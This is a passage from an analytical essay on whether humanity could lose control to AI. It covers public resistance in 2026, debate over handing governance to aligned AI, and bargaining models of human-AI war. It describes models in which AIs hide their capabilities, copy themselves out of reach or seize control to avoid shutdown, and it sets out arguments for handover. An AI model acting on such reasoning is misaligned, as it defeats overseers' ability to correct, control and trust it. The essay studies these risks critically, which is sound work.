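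In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI could far surpass people, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world mental tasks. Mathematics now looks like one of them. In November 2026 an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject. Landymore (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that this threw the mathematical world into disarray.

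Kapoor and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They say AI is improving rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, but is much worse at open-ended work. Their evidence comes from two case studies. According to R&D World, they gave each AI agent six days and a $3,000 budget for using AI models to work on a research question. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Most of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The result may not hold for long, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Mowshowitz (2026) was already discussing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197* at the start of December.

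Whether AI can do such research matters because it might then design its own successors. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI developers were nowhere near this, but conceded that they would be more likely to be wrong if it happened. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that it could be close.

Self-improvement would also weaken the argument about deployment. A company that uses AI to design better AI in its own laboratory avoids most of the slow steps, such as persuading hospitals to buy it or waiting for courts to change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI can't overcome external obstacles by improving its own design. This is a good reply if the worry is how soon AI will transform medicine, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that might seize power, since such a system wouldn't need to wait for permission.

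Their optimism about control is also in doubt. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The delay shows that a leading developer isn't counting on AI being easy to control, though it doesn't prove that control is hard.

"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If this is wrong, whoever controls a sufficiently persuasive AI might be able to talk the public out of resisting.

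Even if they are right about the pace, people could still end up without influence. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that could do much of what humans do, and asks what would be left for people once machines had replaced brain power as well as muscle power. People would still have to decide what to do about this, though slow adoption gives them more time.

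### Resistance in 2026

Americans had clearly noticed AI by late 2026. The research centre AP-NORC titled its report on an October poll with the main finding, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned in the November midterms on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. Democrats won both houses of Congress. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But pro-AI-safety campaign groups did well, the industry's groups did poorly, and strong AI legislation became much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

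But public concern may not last. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety fears took over the discussion of AI in September 2026. The triggers were a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha counts at least one similar episode a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments.

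California provides a clearer example of people using their power. On 11 November its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said the construction site incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company fixes the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market.

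Some people who expect humanity to stay in control do not welcome this kind of resistance. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers, so they give opposition to the cars as an example of protecting the status quo at the expense of progress. If they are right about safety, the ban would be a bad use of people's influence, but it would still be evidence that people can overrule a company that deploys AI.

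The companies themselves have also proposed limits. On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, and want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. They suggest tracking progress with *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on these limits.

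Altman has said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve, and the statement calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a rule that delayed each advance until developers had shown it was safe could matter a great deal. But the proposal won't restrain anyone until developers agree where the thresholds are and who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

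Amodei went a little further the same day, calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. Besides the six-week delay, he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also listed five things he thinks AI legislation should include. Anthropic can drop its waiting period at any time, but a law would bind both Anthropic and its American competitors.

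### How resistance could fail

People might resist too late. If resistance cuts $g$ from 0.9 to 0.6 only after the first ten rounds of losses, the total is about 7.1, much closer to the 10 that people would lose without resisting. Waiting may also make resistance less effective, because people would have less money, fewer relevant skills and fewer jobs that anyone needed them to do. Jedlička's paper gives a historical example of an early decision that became hard to reverse. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and later builders had to work with the result.

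Resistance in one country might also achieve little if other countries carry on. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump told world leaders that whoever wins the race for "super intelligence" wins. A government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own companies, for much the same reason that an insurer hesitates to keep expensive human checks. California could act against Waymo because cars on its freeways have to obey its rules, even if a competitor in Shanghai is safer. A country would find it much harder to give up AI weapons or AI research while its rivals kept theirs.

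The differences between countries, which Jedlička finds encouraging, therefore help more against some dangers than others. Gradual disempowerment would have to happen almost everywhere to be complete, so one large and successful holdout would matter. A takeover might need only one careless country, and strict laws in Europe would do little to stop an AI built elsewhere.

Resistance could also start the conflict it was meant to prevent. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does best by attacking if it expects the other to attack. A popular movement to shut down all advanced AIs would give those AIs good reason to expect an attack. In Carlsmith's terms, the movement would lower the value of cooperating for AIs, though better security could also lower their chance of success. The movement's supporters would do better to act while AIs are still weak, or to offer them an acceptable alternative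 to fighting. Jedlička's loyalists and radicals might also fight each other, and both sides could then hand more power to AI to win.

### What successful correction would look like

A successful correction has to change what companies build or what people let AI decide, so the number of protesters or worried speeches is a poor guide to whether one is happening. It also has to deny somebody powerful something they wanted, because a limit that nobody wished to exceed is little evidence that society can correct itself. And people must keep the skills and authority to intervene again, since one good law won't cover everything that later systems can do.

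California's ban meets these conditions on a small scale. It took a service away from a company that wanted to provide it, and the state can lift the ban or impose another. But it was an easy case, because the mistakes happened in public, one on video, and human drivers could do the same job. It would be harder for a health service to take back treatment decisions after leaving them to AI for ten years, if the AI was cheaper and few of the service's doctors had made such decisions themselves.

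The first real test of OpenAI's proposal would come when a developer had a model that exceeded the agreed limit and could earn billions by releasing it. The limit would have worked if the developer withheld the model even though a rival abroad was about to release its own.

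## The view that handing control to AI could be a good outcome

Most of the people discussed so far want humanity to keep its say over the future. Some people in and around the leading AI companies think humanity might do better to give it up, as long as the AI that takes over actually aims to serve people's interests. The essayist Scott Alexander defended this idea in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). By the end of November, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had publicly rejected it, and critics were arguing about whether to believe them.

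In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) explains that Alexander distinguishes two positions. *Successionism* holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even if this greatly harms humans. Almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. *Handoverism* holds that people should keep putting human interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in control may be the best way to serve those interests. Alexander finds this plausible.

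### The state as a service

The case for handing control to AI rests on seeing the state as a service provider. People need someone to keep the peace, settle disputes and contain epidemics, and until now only other people could do these things. If an AI could do them much better and had the same goals as people, keeping humans in charge would lead to more deaths for little benefit. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports similar thinking inside Anthropic. Supporters of this view point to driverless cars, arguing that once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all.

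But a passenger in a driverless car still chooses the destination. Drivers are also easy to compare, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. Governments have to decide questions such as how much privacy to give up for safety, and people disagree about which result would be better. Customers can also leave a supplier who lets them down, but people would have no way to take back control after a permanent handover.

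How serious these problems are depends on what people hand over. Alexander describes five versions, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different jobs. Kemalism is the secular doctrine of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The Turkish army considered itself the guardian of that doctrine and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before letting civilians govern again. An AI in that role would presumably leave everyday politics to people and step in when they went beyond certain limits. A president has broad powers, but usually for a fixed term and under laws that others make. A parliament of AIs would divide power among many systems. In political philosophy, a *night-watchman state* does little except protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

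The fifth version has no such limits. Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and that people could just ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) takes this to be the version Alexander favours. She thinks the most concrete account of a handover is in *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community.

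### Handover as the least bad option

Many people who expect a handover don't look forward to it. A man who builds AI at one of the big companies told Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, that handing over control wasn't his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other option once it existed. He most feared that everyone might die.

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is a rough guess from a few weeks of conversations, and it seems to include both people who are resigned to a handover and people who would welcome it.

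Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a practical reason for a limited handover of control to AI. As AIs become more capable, refusing to defer to them becomes uncompetitive, and beyond some level people can't control them. One of the main strategies for managing this danger is to let AIs do nearly all the work of building safe successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. The post recommends deferring to AIs that are only a little more capable than this work requires. People would still have to be sure that such an AI wasn't secretly working against them, but they wouldn't have to believe that it would be a wise ruler.

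### The case for self-government

Teslo objects even to a handover that goes well, because people would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. The promised utopia looks to her much closer to a dystopia. She can't see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. She also wonders how people would stay useful to one another, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

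A referendum would only partly solve the problem of consent. It would bind everyone born afterwards, and no later vote could undo it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. He reasoned that we respect the man's choices because we value his freedom, and this choice would end it. Permanently handing control to AI raises the same difficulty for all of humanity.

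Mill also argued, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), that people would become passive even under a good despot who was always wise and kind, because they would have no reason to think about public questions. He added that people look after their own interests more reliably than anyone else does. An aligned superintelligence would undermine the argument about interests, since it might understand people's interests better than they do. The argument about passivity would still apply, and although the AI could respond by leaving people some decisions, it would choose which ones.

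In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) goes further and denies that there is a single human will for an AI to align with. He argues that every person and every group is a coalition of competing wishes. He therefore rejects *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that an AI could work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In Zhou's view, any permanent settlement of human conflicts would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. He trusts nobody with absolute power and states that he does not consent.

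Suppose a town votes narrowly to close its shops on Sundays. The losers can accept this partly because they can campaign to reverse the decision next year. If an AI settled the question for good, they would lose that chance, even if it chose what the majority wanted.

Zhou's argument shows that no AI could be perfectly aligned with everyone. But no human government is either, so it doesn't follow that an AI would govern worse. His argument is strongest against the "God" version. A night watchman AI could let people go on arguing about most things, though it would still have to decide what counts as violence or theft.

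### What the companies say

The dispute reached the general press on 25 November, when Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An old company slide disclosed in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AIs distribute resources based on their own judgment of what to reward in people. But he had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

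Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". According to *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, he opposes handing over governance but thinks letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software is often clearly desirable. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman took his side, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

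Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Based on a 2025 interview, Parekh lists one of them, co-founder Tom Brown, as expecting a "handoff". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

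The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Williams in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the 2023 slide ever got full corporate approval. The remarks about life-critical decisions do seem to be about delegation. The economy described in the 2024 essay is harder to explain that way, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Still, Amodei offered it as only one possibility and said that the AIs' judgements could come from human values. His statements show that he has thought about giving AI some of the work of government, but they don't show that he plans to do it.

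OpenAI has argued the opposite more loudly. In their statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman give human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *built for broad benefit*, says power should be widely distributed and AI should remain subject to human control. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus" of AI safety circles. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has denied being part of such a consensus. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society.

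In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that the companies are debating the wrong thing, since nobody voted to build machines that would replace people, and voters would refuse if asked. If he is right, a company could sincerely promise democratic control of its finished AI after making the most important decision, whether to build it, by itself.

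### Whether there is another plan

Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but he argues that rejecting it isn't a plan. Apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knows of is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies have nothing better to offer, know that people don't want a handover, and so talk about democracy in the hope that someone will work out the details later.

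If a few people controlled an obedient superintelligence, they would have more power than any dictator in history. If everyone had their own AI, people who let their AIs act without waiting for them would get ahead, just as Summit got ahead of Harbour. Governments could agree to keep people in charge everywhere, but someone would have to enforce the agreement, and a very powerful AI might be best at that.

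An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" made a similar point about organisations. He said it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but for decades the organisations that bet on the future of machines did best. These organisations, he said, end up giving more and more of themselves to machines.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz liked the proposal but noted that it requires a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Parekh hopes for billions of AIs working for eight billion people, with no single system in charge, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to gradually lose their influence in that kind of world.

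If CA23 (2026) is right in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, Anthropic would also have only weeks to decide whether to trust an AI with an action that affected everyone. CA23 thinks Anthropic is in practice racing to build the most capable AI it can control. It would then use its lead over competitors for alignment research before gambling on a *pivotal act*, a single action that permanently changes the situation, for example by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Anthropic has not described its strategy this way.

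Mowshowitz is right that nobody has published a convincing plan. The lack of one is weak evidence that no plan could work, since by his account people have only recently begun to take the question seriously.

### Whether comfort without power would be a catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, but so would a bad society that nobody could ever leave, even if the people in it were content. On this definition, a humanity that lives comfortably but has no say over the future has suffered an existential catastrophe if its rulers keep that future far worse than it could have been.

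If AI rulers made the future wonderful, whether they had fulfilled humanity's potential would depend on what that potential is for. Someone who cares about knowledge, art and happy lives might say that they had. But anyone who thinks much of the value lies in people working out for themselves how to live would say that an AI can't do this for them, just as a parent can't grow up for a child.

A different approach is to ask only how well off everyone is. *Hedonists* think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so for them a lack of influence does harm only if it makes people feel worse or leads to bad decisions. Others think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On that view, many people would be worse off without a say, because they want one. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority said they would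 reject a blissful, carefree life as well-kept pets. But an AI could raise later generations to want nothing beyond such a life, and this version of the welfare view would then give little reason to object.

Concern for welfare can also make the comfortable future look terrible. In Bales's case, people flourish on Earth while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way. Suppose Earth supports 10 billion happy people and the rest of the galaxy could support a billion times as many. If the AIs fill it with machinery that feels nothing, nearly all the possible welfare is lost. If they fill it with happy beings of some other kind, total welfare is enormous, and people's lack of influence hardly affects it.

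People who welcome AI successors have something close to that second possibility in mind. The writer Ginevra Davis argues in "The Silicon Man" that humans may be an intermediate step whose purpose is to create what comes next. Teslo says Elon Musk first became interested in AI to oppose the successionism of Google co-founder Larry Page. Musk now describes superintelligence spreading to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed.

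Successionists need a reason to think the successors' lives would be worth having. Intelligence alone is not enough, since a brilliant system might feel nothing or pursue something worthless. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano distinguished the question of whether people should treat an AI kindly from the question of whether they should give it the future. Many people, for example, believe that animals deserve kindness but do not want them to run the world.

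### How much a small mismatch would matter

People who would gladly hand control to an aligned AI still have to find out whether a particular AI is aligned, and their tests could miss something. How bad that would be depends on the kind of mistake.

Suppose people care equally about comfort and freedom, and an AI divides a fixed stock of resources between them. If $w$ is the share that goes to comfort, let the value of the result to people be

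$$V=2\sqrt{w(1-w)}$$

An even split between comfort and freedom gives the highest value, $V = 1$. An AI that cares slightly too much about comfort might give comfort 60 percent, which would lower $V$ to 0.98. People lose 2 percent, so this resembles Thorstad's harmless AI that cares a bit too much about green tea. But an AI that ignores freedom gives everything to comfort, and $V$ falls to zero. Before the handover, when people still protected their own freedom, the two AIs might have been hard to tell apart.

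In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that, under certain conditions, an AI that keeps optimising an incomplete list of what people value can make them worse off without limit. They also showed that letting people update the AI's goal over time can help, but a permanent handover would rule out this remedy.

Small errors could also grow. Suppose each generation of AI designs the next, and each shifts another percentage point of resources from freedom to comfort. People have lost 2 percent of the original value after 10 generations, 40 percent after 40, and all of it after 50. The loss would be hardest to notice early on, when it would be easiest to correct. A good AI would try to prevent such drift because it would want its successors to share its goals, but an AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to preserve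 its error.

### Whether people could take control back

The obvious precaution is to make the handover reversible, although it would then be closer to delegation. Suppose human rule is worth 60, rule by a good AI 100 and rule by a bad AI nothing. If the handover is permanent, people should accept it only if they are more than 60 percent sure that the AI is good. Now suppose they have a chance $r$ of getting human rule back if the AI turns out to be bad. With $p$ as the probability that it is good, they should accept if

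$$100p+60r(1-p)>60$$

If $r$ is 0.9, they need to be only about 13 percent sure.

But $r$ is the chance of removing a *bad* AI, which might do everything it could to stay. MIRI's objection to safety tests could also be raised against a rehearsal in which the AI gave power back.

The Roman Republic had a kind of reversible handover. In an emergency, a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and for about three centuries dictators generally gave the power back. In the first century BC, Sulla and then Julius Caesar, each backed by an army, held the office without that time limit. The earlier dictators had depended on soldiers and fellow aristocrats who wanted the republic to continue, but a superintelligence in charge of automated armies and factories might not depend on anyone.

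A good AI would pose a different problem. Suppose people asked for control back and the AI was sure they were about to start a nuclear war. If it always gave control back when asked, people would keep the final say, including the power to make terrible mistakes, but if it did so only when it agreed with them, the handover would not really be reversible. Alexander's "God" would have to follow its own judgement, because people would have asked it to.

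A more limited handover has better prospects. People could give an AI one job for a fixed term, keep its computing power under separate human control, retain staff who could do the job themselves and require a new vote to renew the arrangement. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to require AI companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. That would make it harder for a handover to happen without anyone outside the companies noticing.

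Ord would prefer to wait. He proposes a "long reflection", in which humanity first makes itself safe from immediate dangers and then takes as long as it needs to decide what kind of future it wants. People could still choose a handover at the end of it, whereas a permanent handover now would rule out the reflection. But during the wait, people would go on dying of diseases that a good AI might have cured. Waiting would also require some way to stop anyone from building a superintelligence in the meantime.

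## Whether sidelining takes a fight

Humans could lose control to AI without the war that many people imagine. A handover involves no violence, and gradual disempowerment may not either. Whether AIs and humans would fight is therefore a separate question from whether humans would keep their influence. Political scientists have a standard approach to whether two sides will fight, which they developed for states. Like humans and misaligned AIs, states often want incompatible things and have nobody above them to enforce their agreements.

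### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever go to war. He showed that, because war is costly, under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting.

In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. An even chance of $100 is worth $50, so after the $20 cost, war is worth $30 to each side. Both sides do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. The set of such splits is the *bargaining range*.

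The same reasoning applies to an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, that might fight humanity. Suppose the AI would win with probability $p$ and the winner would take everything. War costs the AI $a$ and humans $h$, measured as shares of what is at stake. Humans can expect $1-p-h$ from fighting and the AI can expect $p-a$. Both prefer peace if the human share $x$ satisfies

$$1-p-h<x<1-p+a$$

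The range is $a+h$ wide, so it exists whenever war would harm either side. As an invented example, suppose the harm would be 0.03 to the AI and 0.2 to humans. A share can't fall below zero.

| AI's chance of winning | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.08 |

In every row of the table, there is a peace deal that both sides prefer to war. But when the AI is 95 percent likely to win, such a deal leaves humans with at most 8 percent of what is at stake, and they would accept a deal that gave them nothing rather than fight. Peace therefore doesn't guarantee humans a say over the future.

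Fearon assumed that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, and that neither would rather gamble for everything than take a safe share. He thought both reasonable for most states, but the second might not hold for some AIs. An AI whose goal required control of the whole planet would get little from half of it, so it might prefer an even chance of winning everything.

### Disagreement about who would win

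If a peaceful bargain almost always exists, war happens only when something stops the two sides from reaching or keeping it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that the usual obstacles would be especially large between AIs and humans. He considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with human goals. He leaves out much stronger AIs, which might lose as little by fighting people as a person loses by stepping on an anthill.

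The first obstacle is disagreement about who would win. If both of Fearon's states are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. In the AI illustration, suppose humans think the AI has a 40 percent chance of winning, while the AI puts its own chance at 70 percent. Humans will insist on a share of at least 0.40, but the AI will leave them at most 0.33. The bargaining range disappears once the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than $a+h$, which is 0.23 here.

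Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about their chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning from its test scores. There has never been such a war to learn from, and some weapons that work on people, such as germs, would not affect software. Many people might also refuse to believe that an AI could be more than an obedient tool, and so feel certain of winning.

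The two sides could compare what they know, but each would have reason to mislead the other. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise largely because its leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare attack. The Japanese knew they were stronger than Russia believed, but they couldn't prove it without giving away how they planned to win.

An AI would have another reason to hide its strength, because people might shut it down if they knew. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a world in which humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. Under certain conditions, including that hiding takes little effort and is hard to detect, every highly capable AI then hides its abilities. Even AIs that share human goals do so, as long as they value continuing to run, so hiding doesn't prove bad intentions. It would still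 leave people overconfident about winning a war against AIs.

This obstacle should shrink if one side becomes overwhelmingly strong. A superintelligence could probably predict the result of a war and might be able to demonstrate its strength harmlessly, for example by briefly taking over a well-defended computer network. People would then be more likely to settle, but on the terms in the bottom row of the table.

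### Deals that neither side can trust

Two sides that agree about the odds can still fight if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose the AI has a 0.5 chance of winning today but will soon have a 0.95 chance. Humans can expect 0.30 from fighting now and at most 0.08 from waiting. A permanent deal that gave humans 0.35 would be better for both sides than fighting. But nothing would make the AI keep the deal once it is stronger, so humans have a reason to attack first.

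Political scientists call this a *preventive war*. In Fearon's account, the weakening side fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", whether or not it expects an attack later. By that reasoning, people might start a war with an AI that had no plans to hurt them, because they expected to have little influence once it was stronger.

The comparison of 0.30 with 0.08 leaves out the possibility that the AI gives humans everything until its power grows. If that period is a share $s$ of everything at stake, waiting is worth at most $s+0.08(1-s)$ to humans, which exceeds 0.30 only if $s$ is above about 0.24. Two years is a tiny part of the future, so an AI that expected to be far stronger by then could hardly offer enough unless people cared very little about what came afterwards.

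Goldstein expects large shifts of this kind because AI abilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes jump unexpectedly, and may grow even faster once AIs improve themselves. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of bargaining failure between states.

An advantage to attacking first also makes deals harder to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 if it strikes first and 0.4 if humans do. Humans will now attack unless they get a share of at least 0.40, and the AI will leave them at most 0.43, so the bargaining range has almost vanished. If the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, there is no bargaining range left. Striking first could matter this much if an AI could copy itself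 out of reach before anyone noticed, or if people could cut its power before it copied itself. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars on their own, but thinks they make other causes more dangerous.

Some concessions shift the balance of power by themselves. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take Czechoslovakia's border regions, where most of its fortifications stood, which left the country much less able to resist the next demand. Goldstein thinks disputes about off-switches and self-improvement would raise the same problem. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, and people who let an AI improve itself a little make it a little more powerful.

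Fearon's model also suggests that a rising power can benefit from limiting its own growth, because this removes the other side's reason to attack. Goldstein accordingly proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Mohseni recommends setting up ways to bind AIs to future terms while people can still halt development, although these would have to constrain an AI that might later outthink whoever enforced them.

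AIs might be better than states at making believable promises, for example by changing their own goals or letting others inspect how they work. But DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), points out that two AIs able to make binding commitments could commit to incompatible demands, such as 50 percent of what they are bargaining over for one and 70 percent for the other. His model covers only bargaining between AIs, and people might be unable to check such commitments.

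### Whether peace requires giving up the off-switch

Saklakov (2026) is more pessimistic in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. He argues that no stable peace is possible unless the AI would lose something by seizing control, because rational humans would otherwise foresee the danger and try to shut the AI down first.

In his model, an AI earns a reward $r$ in every period until humans shut it down. Suppose it values each period 1 percent less than the one before and has a 1 percent chance of being shut down in each period. Staying under human control is then worth about $50r$. Seizing control is worth $99r$ minus whatever the AI loses in the process, so it will seize control unless that loss is above about $49r$.

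The model assumes that every attempt to seize control succeeds. It also leaves out deals, which is a large part of why conflict looks inevitable. If people could convincingly promise never to shut the AI down, staying peaceful would be worth $100r$ to the AI, and it would have no reason to seize control. But by making that promise, people would give up the off-switch, one of their main ways of keeping a say over the future.

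In the online discussion of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one reader doubted that AIs could be bargained with and compared them to an earthquake or an incoming asteroid. This seems wrong for an AI that plans ahead, because it would consider what people offered or threatened. Another reader thought it unlikely that all humans would be on one side and all AIs on the other. Goldstein replied that his argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Divisions among people could still matter, since an AI might make a separate deal with one country and leave the others worse off.

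### How far a war would go

Goldstein's third obstacle mostly concerns what happens after a war starts. Enemies often show some restraint, such as not using nuclear weapons. In his example, each side's payoff is 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

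Human enemies form this expectation more easily when there is a *focal point*, an obvious line that each side expects the other to respect. A coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can be one. It also helps if both sides have similar things to lose. A government may spare enemy cities because it wants the enemy to spare its own.

AIs might have no cities or civilians for people to spare in a war, and people might be unable to attack AIs' data centres without killing humans nearby. Goldstein suggests setting new limits on fighting in advance. People could give AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a group of computers they would destroy if AIs attacked that city.

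Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would go to war merely because they failed to coordinate on a focal point, since they could talk to each other. AIs and humans could talk too, so a lack of focal points is probably a weaker reason to expect war than hidden strength or a sudden shift in power. It is a better reason to expect that a war would be hard to limit.

### Whether AIs would leave people alone

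Some optimists expect neither war nor hard bargaining, because creatures with different goals often coexist. People keep bees, swim away from jellyfish and mostly ignore plankton. They could try to wipe out jellyfish, but avoiding them takes less effort. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with them, so on this view it doesn't make destruction more likely.

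An AI's abilities alone don't determine what it would do. But the number of species that people ignore is a poor guide to how an AI would treat people, because most of those species have little that people want. Many rainforest animals have suffered badly because people wanted their land, even though those people had nothing against them. As Bales argues, whether an AI would want what people have depends largely on how broad its goal is.

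Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. But if the AI wanted their resources, it could harm them without a war by outbidding them.

The lasting partnerships that sometimes form between very unequal species are not reassuring either. Some last only while the stronger partner needs the weaker one. Most of America's horse and mule population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced the animals, though nobody had fought them. In other partnerships, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's breeding, as people do with farm animals and pets, and even a pet that lives very well has little say in how it lives.

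### A peaceful deal can still be a bad one

Mohseni's main reply to hopes of peaceful coexistence is that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be much less than it had before the other side appeared. A peaceful deal that wastes nothing and is acceptable to both sides can therefore still leave humans worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

In his model, an AI that doesn't care about people will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

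$$x_h<(1-\theta)+\gamma$$

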